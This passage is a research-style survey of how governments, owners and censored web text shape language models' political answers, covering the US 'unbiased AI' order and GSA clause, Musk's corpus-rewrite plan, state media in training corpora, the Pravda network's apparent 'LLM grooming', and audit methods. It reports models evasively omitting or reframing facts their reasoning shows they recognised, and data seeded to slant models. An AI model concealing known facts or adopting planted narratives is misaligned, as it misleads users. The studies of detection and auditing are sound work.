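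These principles concern a model's answers, and the order contains no rule about which texts a training corpus should include. It also lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's hidden instructions. On one reading, a developer could sell the government a model with a political slant as long as it disclosed the slant. If a vendor breaks its contract and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

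In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, explained how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary document about the model, system or data.

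Agencies don't have to ask about training, but they can ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The answer to the last question could reveal a filter built to satisfy the Chinese standards, if the vendor knew about it and answered honestly.

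Hickok (2026), of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB does not ask vendors where their data came from. OMB also lets vendors supply their own test results and does not require an independent evaluation. A developer could complete the required paperwork without revealing that it had filtered out one side of a dispute.

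### Does the order require neutrality or impose a view?

The order's defenders can point to real failures. The order describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, and a model that celebrated the achievements of other races but refused to celebrate those of white people. Defenders can also point to broader evidence of a slant. SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never gave only a right-leaning answer.

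These results give the complaint some support, but they depend on which issues the newspaper chose and what it counted as left-leaning. They also do not show whether the slant came from the web, a pretraining filter or post-training. A government has some right to decide what it buys, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else under the order.

Critics answer that an order against ideology should not single out one ideology. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "destructive" ideologies. Its definition of DEI covers the suppression of facts about race and sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A rule against suppressing facts protects accuracy, but researchers and politicians disagree about how well these concepts describe the world, so forbidding their inclusion could favour one side. OMB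 left out the reference to DEI when it restated the neutrality principle, which made the wording more even-handed.

At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and encouraged all American companies to reject Marxism in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). His remarks gave critics more reason for suspicion, and his request went well beyond federal purchasing, though it had no legal force. Brookings, a Washington think tank, contrasts Trump's approach with that of his predecessor, Joe Biden, whose AI order emphasised protection against discrimination.

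How officials enforce the order is a better test of its neutrality than the speeches. Hickok reports that civil society groups told OMB that xAI's chatbot Grok broke the order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform available to more than three million people. If officials acted only against left-leaning models, they would be using a neutral rule to favor some viewpoints in what agencies buy. One case does not establish that pattern, especially since Hickok does not report that the administration had punished any other vendor under the order.

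### The purchasing rules in late 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said the draft's vague standards would make it hard to implement, SUN MEDIA reports. The alliance asked GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts instead of strict compliance. The data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

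GSA made large concessions in the final clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause removes most references to "unbiased AI principles" and drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. This duty covers training as well as run-time controls, but the clause sets no standard for training data. The government can test the model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause apparently leaves undefined, and can suspend its use at any time.

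*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports mixed reactions. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an agency could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, though it would have less room to do so than under the earlier drafts.

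The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's normal regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language to apply the original principles. Its memo describes compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). OMB's guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

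None of these rules requires a company to filter its pretraining data, and a company could satisfy a federal buyer more cheaply with hidden instructions or post-training. Still, a developer that expects the government to test for "ideological content" might leave out disputed sources as a precaution, much as Qing publishers avoided risky subjects.

### Elon Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Musk, as xAI's owner, has made a more sweeping demand than either government. On 20 June 2025 he wrote on X that xAI would use an upcoming version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain Grok on the result. His reason was that any model trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*).

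Musk, who had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", also asked users to post "divisive facts" for the training, meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. He did not say who would decide which statements were true or what would happen to the original texts.

Rewriting training data is an ordinary technique, as JD.com's rewritten web pages show, and its cost would not necessarily be an obstacle. At an assumed $1 per million tokens written, rewriting a corpus the size of Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens) would cost about $6 million.

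Accuracy would be harder to achieve. Grok was trained on the data that Musk considered faulty, so it would need another source of truth to correct it. It could look up a date or a statistic, but many political disputes are about which facts matter and what caused them. A single model might answer such questions the same way across millions of documents, replacing the disagreements among many authors with its own answers. This would give the corpus the consistent story that the false biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* lacked.

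Musk's announcement is evidence of what he wanted, but not of how xAI trained its later models, and the company's documents provide little information about that training. According to Hickok, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a document describing a model's training and risks. A card published later acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about how xAI had reduced it, and an updated card for Grok 4.1 did not mention bias. Changes in Grok's answers would not show how xAI trained it, because edits to its hidden instructions could also explain them.

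### How the demands compare

The table adds the European Union's restrictions on Russian state outlets, which Tilde used when it filtered its corpus.

| Demand | Legal force | Where it applies | How specific it is | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2025 standards | Recommended, but support the registration of services | Corpus, post-training and outputs | Exact percentages, broad political categories | The standards, but not necessarily a company's keywords or records |
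| US order and OMB guidance | Binding on federal agencies, and on vendors through contracts | Mainly outputs, with optional questions about training | General principles | The rules, but not necessarily vendors' answers |
| GSA contract clause | Binding on contractors that accept it | Design, training and outputs | "Reasonable efforts" | The clause, but not necessarily the government's tests |
| Musk's plan | None, but the owner can direct the company | The whole corpus | No published criteria | The announcement |
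| EU restrictions on Russian outlets | Binding on distribution, uncertain for training | Corpus, as Tilde applied them | Named outlets | The names of the outlets |

Specific rules can still be broad. The Chinese rules set exact percentages, but applying them depends on how a reviewer interprets a phrase such as "national image". The EU's restrictions are narrower because they name outlets, so anyone can check whether a corpus includes them. They also exclude texts by publisher, as the Catholic Index did, and would exclude even an accurate weather report from a banned outlet.

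Developers also differ in how easily they can refuse. An American company can decline federal contracts and keep its other customers, although losing the government's business might be expensive. A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to deal with the regulator. At xAI, employees who objected to Musk's plan could argue or resign, but outsiders would have no formal way to challenge it.

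## What measurements of corpora and deployed models show

A government can also influence a model without giving its developer an order, through the censored web text that worried Tilde's team. Several research teams have measured this influence, and others have tested how finished models answer political questions.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts gave the first demonstration in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since May 2015, with Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publishing them, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources for its most sensitive pages. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the site returned an error.

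Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia by 2019, which made it attractive to developers. Censorship partly explains the difference. Earlier research found that when China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, even editors outside the country contributed less, because they had fewer readers to write for.

Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, an older technology in which a program represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Another team had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same method. For each political word, Yang and Roberts calculated

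favourability = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

They did this with two sets of positive and negative words. One came from Communist Party propaganda, which associates China with stability and prosperity and Western democracy with chaos and decline. The other was a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more favourable Baidu Baike was than Wikipedia. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

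| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Protest and other collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents and others the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences match the Party's views, but the result for dissidents depends on which set of words is used. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contained too little about dissidents for the program to learn a clear association. Of 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller.

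The differences carried over when Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples but different embeddings. The programs were about equally accurate overall, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed that they made different mistakes. One headline was about Taiwan's president hoping Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A program using Baidu's embeddings labelled it negative, while one using Wikipedia's correctly labelled it positive.

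Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias, such as who chooses to edit them. They treat Wikipedia as the nearest available substitute for an uncensored Baidu Baike.

### State-coordinated text in a web corpus

Roberts and Yang later joined a larger team that looked for the same influence in large language models. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues use six studies to argue that government control of the media already affects commercial models through their training data, though they consider no single study decisive.

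They started with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, regardless of who publishes it. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from China's central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then searched for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl.

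A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. To choose the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third text. Among pairs just above the chosen threshold, one assistant saw copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The overall share can therefore understate how common matching documents are on the subjects a government cares about.

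Most matched documents shared passages with an article rather than reprinting all of it, often on a page that combined several texts. Waight and colleagues think the main cause is the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet, rather than newspapers printing a required script. A match also does not show that the author agreed with the text, since a critic's document could match by quoting a long passage from a speech.

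Only about 12% of the matched documents came from known government or Chinese news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. A blocklist like the one Tilde used against Russian outlets would therefore miss most of this text.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, reports that state-produced news was 41 times more common in the corpus than Chinese Wikipedia. But that figure includes documents from any website that share text with state-coordinated media, while it includes Wikipedia documents only from Wikipedia's own web address. When the team used the same text-matching method for Wikipedia, 0.13% of the corpus matched, so the state-coordinated text was about 12 times more common.

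The study also measures only part of censorship's effect on a corpus, because it counts the official text that is present but cannot count the criticism that people deleted or never wrote.

### Whether commercial models learned it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, and they might have filtered out text from state-coordinated media. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether the companies' models could reproduce such text. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words distinctive of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first half of each phrase and checked whether the continuation closely matched the real ending.

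The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases, but it does not show how much state media they were trained on, because the researchers chose common phrases, which are easier to memorise.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, they trained Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on additional Chinese documents. It had originally seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

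- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar subjects, dates and lengths;
- other Chinese web pages, excluding those that matched state-coordinated media.

All three versions then had the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about China, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so.

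When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on other web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news called the political system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar characters, such as Japanese.

The new model "won" almost 80% of the comparisons, but that figure does not measure how much its answers changed. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of state media in ordinary pretraining, because text seen late in training influences models more. Waight and colleagues call the experiment evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

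### The same question in two languages

If models draw more on Chinese text when answering in Chinese, their answers to questions in Chinese should show more of the state's influence. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers into a single language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. When the questions were about China, they chose the answer to the version asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, no more than chance would explain, so GPT-3.5 was not more positive about everything in Chinese.

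The team then used language models as judges for a larger set of questions. The judges rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the higher percentage. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from Chinese coverage of those countries.

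The same pattern appeared with real questions from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests from the ChatGPT collection, half were for help writing something, such as a school essay or a work document. A slanted answer could therefore end up in texts that other people read, and later in another corpus.

These comparisons don't rule out that people who write in Chinese simply think more highly of their government, whether or not it controls the media. The team's last study helps with this objection by looking at other countries. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so one government has most of the influence over text in that language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language.

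For countries with little press freedom, models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than their answers in English. For countries where the press is freest, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. If national pride explained the gap, it should have appeared for these countries too. The pattern held in most checks that replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the country where the language is spoken.

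This is a correlation among 37 countries, which do not include Russia or any Arabic-speaking state. Less free countries might differ in other ways that affect a model, such as how much text exists in their languages. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages with little training data. A small study of vaccination schedules suggested that public health agencies can influence models similarly, so the mechanism may not be specific to censorship or politics.

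### The results on newer models

Most of the models in the *Nature* paper were obsolete by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the language gap tends to be smaller in countries with more press freedom, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

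A change in how refusals are handled affects the comparison with the older models. The new tests exclude any question that a model refused in either language, whereas in the paper, refusals went to the judge and usually lost to a real answer. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the new results cover a smaller and possibly milder set of questions for DeepSeek.

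Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory. Larger models usually memorise more, but part of the increase may come from how the models were tested. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without commentary and were allowed longer answers.

The gap between languages is an incomplete measure of slant, because a model can favour China in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer about China was more favourable in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already very favourable and used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* also had judges choose between different models' answers in the same language, then combined these results with the comparisons between languages into a single ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most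 favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of winning a comparison.

### One language, two scripts

Comparisons between Chinese and English also reflect differences in grammar and the effects of translation. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt avoided much of this problem in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) by asking the same Chinese questions in two scripts. People in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. The researchers expected to find more "sanitized content", their term for text that has survived censorship or self-censorship, in Simplified Chinese.

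Researchers asked seven models to "tell me about" more than 1,000 sensitive subjects, including 582 censored keywords and 500 political prisoners. For comparison, they also asked about 491 ordinary nouns. They repeated each question ten times. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, one answer mentioned "tense relations" with the Han Chinese majority. When they asked in Traditional characters, one answer described surveillance, camps and genocide.

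They compared the answers in four ways. They counted refusals, measured how positive or negative the answers were, analysed word associations, and trained a classifier on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia to recognise censored writing. Because the classifier might have learned only the style of each encyclopedia, they tested it on news articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. It labelled 91% of the articles correctly.

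Every model showed a difference on at least one measure when the question was in Chinese, but only GPT-4o did so on all four. Four of the seven models produced significantly more censored-looking text in Simplified Chinese, according to the classifier. The refusals are the weakest evidence. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as possible censorship bias, and the models together refused more often in Traditional Chinese (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850), the opposite of what one would expect if mainland censorship were causing the refusals.

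### The Pravda network

Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, but they expect future attempts. Other researchers suspect that Russia has already begun, because the Pravda network, whose sites Tilde blocked, publishes on a very large scale but seems to attract few human readers. They suggest that the network is meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. This tactic, which they call "LLM grooming", would add text to the corpus rather than remove any.

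The effect is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that about a third of answers from ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network. Later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning. They argued that chatbots referred to these sites mainly on subjects that reliable sources had covered little. The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard deliberately included some requests for help spreading a claim, so neither test shows how often chatbots repeat such claims in general.

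Neither test shows that the network's text affected pretraining, because many chatbots search the web before answering. FDD (2026), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, explains that these searches often lead users to state media because it is free, whereas prominent Western news sites charge readers. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article may have found it through a web search. If so, the company could fix the problem by changing its search tool, without retraining the model.

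### Refusals and omissions

Other researchers have tested deployed models without examining any training data. Noels and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between hard and soft censorship, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They classified 3.3% of the 156,486 answers as refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused much more often in Russian than in most other languages. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused more questions about people born in China than about people from elsewhere. DeepSeek, for instance, declined to answer a question about the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Google's Gemini, with its normal safety filters on, most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries.

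Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out facts about them that most other models mentioned. But the evidence on omissions is thin. Leaving out a type of crime counted as an omission only if at least 80% of the models mentioned it, and that much agreement existed for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. The models that omitted the most also tended to write the shortest answers.

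The study may also have excluded some of the effects of pretraining filters. Noels and colleagues set aside the 8.8% of answers that described the wrong person or invented details, because they thought a company was unlikely to make its model do this on purpose. But Rathi and Radford's models, trained without medical text, answered medical questions with confident nonsense. If a developer had removed text about a dissident from the corpus, the model might invent a biography, and Noels and colleagues would have discarded that answer as an error.

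Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for censorship by comparing DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out first, which users can also read. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored in the news. It returned an error or a blank for only 12. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. Neither happened with 20 less sensitive topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

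The reasoning shows that the model had identified the subject before giving an answer that avoided it. It does not prove that the model had learned the censored facts, because the model could have copied the keywords from the question. To estimate what an unfiltered answer would look like, the researchers gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared the two models' answers. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared only in the second model's answer. Since DeepSeek trained both models, this comparison would miss anything that the company had removed from both.

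American companies' models can also be reluctant to discuss politics. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, published a study of how models respond to requests to criticise political leaders. Fortune (2026) presents the study's findings on American models as a censorship problem that goes beyond training data. A company could cause such reluctance by training a model to be cautious about public figures, without removing anything from the corpus.

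### From refusing to reframing

A study from August 2026 suggests that censorship in Chinese models is becoming harder to notice. For *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues tested nine open-weight models that can describe images, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 pictures on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English to questions about pictures and to text-only prompts.

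Two language models judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the government's account. An answer that called detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers" would be classified as promotion but not refusal. Three human experts checked a sample of 200 answers, and their majority judgment matched the models' about 89% of the time.

Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds that an answer would promote the official account. For example, if 10% of a model's English answers did so, tripling the odds would raise the share in Chinese to 25%. The effect appeared in every model, including the two from outside China. Chinese models also promoted the official account more often than the others, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on the judge. Answers promoted it most often, 36.5% of the time, when the researchers asked about a political subject in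 words alone. With some famous images, answers still promoted it when models were shown only a silhouette, so the models were apparently responding to the subject they recognised rather than to visible details.

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while promotion of the official account rose. Users of the newer models therefore get fewer of the warnings that refusals provide. The trend is consistent with China's 2025 standards, which discourage refusing too many political questions. But the standards may not have caused it, because the newer Qwen models were also somewhat larger and the latest had a different design. All the models tested were small, so the results may not apply to the companies' best ones.

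### Why an answer does not reveal its cause

Suppose a model gives a bland account of a massacre and leaves out the number of deaths. At least four things could have produced this answer:

| Cause | How it could produce the answer | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Censored web text | Most pages in that language already omit the deaths | State-coordinated text in CulturaX; language gaps in American models |
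| Pretraining filter | The developer removed pages that mention the deaths | None of these studies tests it directly |
| Post-training | The developer trained the model on evasive answers | Refusals written for a particular question; DeepSeek-R1's evasive answers |
| Run-time control | A hidden instruction or a separate program changes or blocks the answer | Error messages and identical fixed refusals |

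The evidence can sometimes rule out a cause. An error message points to a run-time control, as Noels and colleagues assume. Yang, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study, *R1dacted*, which found that some of DeepSeek-R1's censorship was in the model's parameters, so not all of it could come from the company's servers. But both pretraining and post-training alter the parameters, so this finding does not show which stage introduced the censorship, or whether both did.

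The effects of a censored web are especially hard to distinguish from those of a pretraining filter. In the earlier example, a developer's filter cut the share of critical texts on a topic from 30% to about 4%. If the state had instead already cut it to 4% by deleting web pages, and the developer had used everything that was left, the two corpora could be identical, and so could the models trained on them. Identifying who removed the criticism would then require evidence about the data or the developer's decisions, because questioning the models could not reveal it.

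A gap between languages has the same weakness. Censored web text is a good explanation for the gap in American models, since their developers have no obvious reason to flatter the Chinese government and the gap varies with press freedom across many countries. But developers might also widen the gap by doing less post-training in Chinese, or by using a quality filter that scores polished state news above forum posts where people complain.

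None of these studies isolates the effect of filtering pretraining data for political reasons. Waight and colleagues show that a state can influence a model without filtering its corpus, and the Llama experiment shows that adding official text can change answers. Political filtering is plausible for Chinese models because national standards include rules for rejecting sources and removing forbidden text. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's praise for China in English could come from filtering, censored Chinese websites, post-training, or all three.

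## How an outsider could detect a political filter

An auditor who suspects a political filter may have only a chat window, or may also have the model's parameters, the training corpus or the developer's records of the training run. With more access, the auditor can rule out more of the other explanations for a suspicious answer, such as censored web text or post-training.

### Matched questions and missing facts

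An auditor with only a chat window can ask matched questions, which differ in a single respect. The auditor can put the same question to several models, ask it in several languages, or change the leader or country it is about.

Changing the country in a request helps distinguish political censorship from general caution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, sent ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers refused substantially more often when the setting was China. The fictional setting is useful because even a fair model might treat real governments differently based on their records. When the requests were in Chinese, models more often evaded them without refusing, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed part of the effect.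 Liu and colleagues could not tell which stage of development had caused the effect.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, also checks for general caution by comparing how often models comply with requests about harmless political claims and about 50 accurate statements critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. For ten of 19 models, compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points when the requests concerned the critical statements. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about the critical statements (83%) than with those about the harmless claims (70%), so its reluctance concerned politics in general.

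Neutral questions can also show that an apparent sign of censorship may have another cause. When Ahmed and colleagues tested models in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, Llama 3.2 was among those whose answers looked more censored in Simplified. But its answers also differed significantly between the scripts on ordinary nouns, so censorship may not explain its result.

To find omissions, an auditor needs a list of facts that a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues used the facts that most models mentioned, but they warn that their panel of mostly Western models might exaggerate omissions by other models. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, built a more detailed list of over 1,500 facts. They had an uncensored model answer each of 90 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects 20 times, kept the facts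 that appeared in at least three answers, and had another model check them.

They then asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models each question ten times. The models often gave false answers but occasionally answered correctly. If a model sometimes describes an event accurately, its developer cannot have filtered everything about that event out of the training data, so post-training is a better explanation for the false answers. An auditor should therefore repeat each question, because one correct answer is stronger evidence that a model has learned a fact than nine omissions are that it hasn't. But Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers, so their result does not show that the models have learned everything they leave out.

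### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see the probability it gives to each possible next word, and some companies reveal these probabilities for their private models. Outsiders can use the probabilities to test more directly what data the developer used for training.

Phrase completion, which Waight and colleagues used to look for state media in training data, needs only the model's output, though access to the model's probabilities makes it more sensitive. To look for a political filter, an auditor could test the model on well-known passages from a government's critics and equally common ones from its supporters. If the model completed many of the supporters' passages and none of the critics', the auditor would have reason to investigate further.

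A completed passage does not prove that the original document was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers made models complete six chosen sequences that did not appear word for word in their training data. A failed completion proves even less about whether the document was included, since commercial models failed to complete at least nine in ten of the state-media phrases that Waight and colleagues tried.

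Membership inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. It works because training on a text makes a model slightly better at predicting it. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the auditor also needs a reference, ideally a nearly identical model trained without the text.

The best recent test had such a reference. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for subject and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as the reference.

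The table shows how well the method worked with different references, for documents that the model had seen once. The middle column gives the chance that the method scored a document from the training data above one from outside it (guessing would give 50%). The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used a whole collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

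| Reference | Correct ranking of two documents | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Public version from before midtraining | 60% | 87 |
| Model trained on the same data in a different order | 75% | 14 |
| Exact twin | 77% | 13 |

Without a reference, the best method ranked documents correctly only 57% of the time. Even with the exact twin as the reference, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 0.2% of the documents an auditor screened had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that threshold would be false positives.

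An auditor is therefore much more likely to get a useful answer about a newspaper's archive than about one article. Post-training is not a serious obstacle, since 89% of the average effect survived it. Repetition also makes detection easier. At the same 1% threshold, the researchers detected 79% of the papers they had inserted eight times.

But training on similar texts can look like training on the texts themselves. Most of the inserted material was scientific papers, and the model also became better at predicting papers it had never seen. This improvement was almost twice as large as the additional effect of inserting a particular paper. A model trained on official reports of a protest might likewise become better at predicting critical reports that its developer had removed. To tell the difference, the auditor needs critical reports that come from the same source and that the developer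 definitely did not use.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) shows how to use such texts. The method scores each passage of a document, combines the scores, and compares the document with others from the same source that the developer did not use. It can then test the whole collection, or list the documents that the developer probably used, with a limit on the expected share listed wrongly. These guarantees hold only if the documents known to be unused are comparable to those being tested. The method also needs a few documents known to have been in the training data, and obtaining them may require the developer's help.

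Niu and colleagues assume that a document was not in the training data unless there is enough evidence that it was. This protects developers from false accusations of copying, but it makes the method unsuitable for proving that a filter removed something, because a weak test would find no evidence even if the document was there. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) makes the same objection to existing methods and proposes a test, called PRISM, that looks for positive evidence that a developer did not use a dataset. Publishers, for example, could use it to check whether a company had kept a promise to exclude their work. An auditor looking for a political filter would still have to find out why the dataset was absent.

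### How fast a model learns the missing material

Outsiders who can train a model further can test whether knowledge of a subject is missing from it or only suppressed. They train it on some of the apparently missing material and measure how quickly it can produce the rest. This should take little training if the model had already learned the subject, while a model that never learned it should need to be taught all of it.

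In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked this reasoning on small models whose training history was known. Kaleem invented 156 people and taught some models the birthplaces of 108 of them. Other models never saw 48 of those birthplaces. A third group learned those 48 and was then trained to suppress them, with the lower layers locked so that the knowledge had to remain inside.

The suppressed and never-taught models gave nearly indistinguishable answers. Kaleem then retrained the models on half of the 48 people and tested them on the other half. The suppressed models improved more, and this difference separated them from the never-taught ones with scores between 0.65 and 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes, simple classifiers that detect whether a fact is present in a model's internal activity, did so even better.

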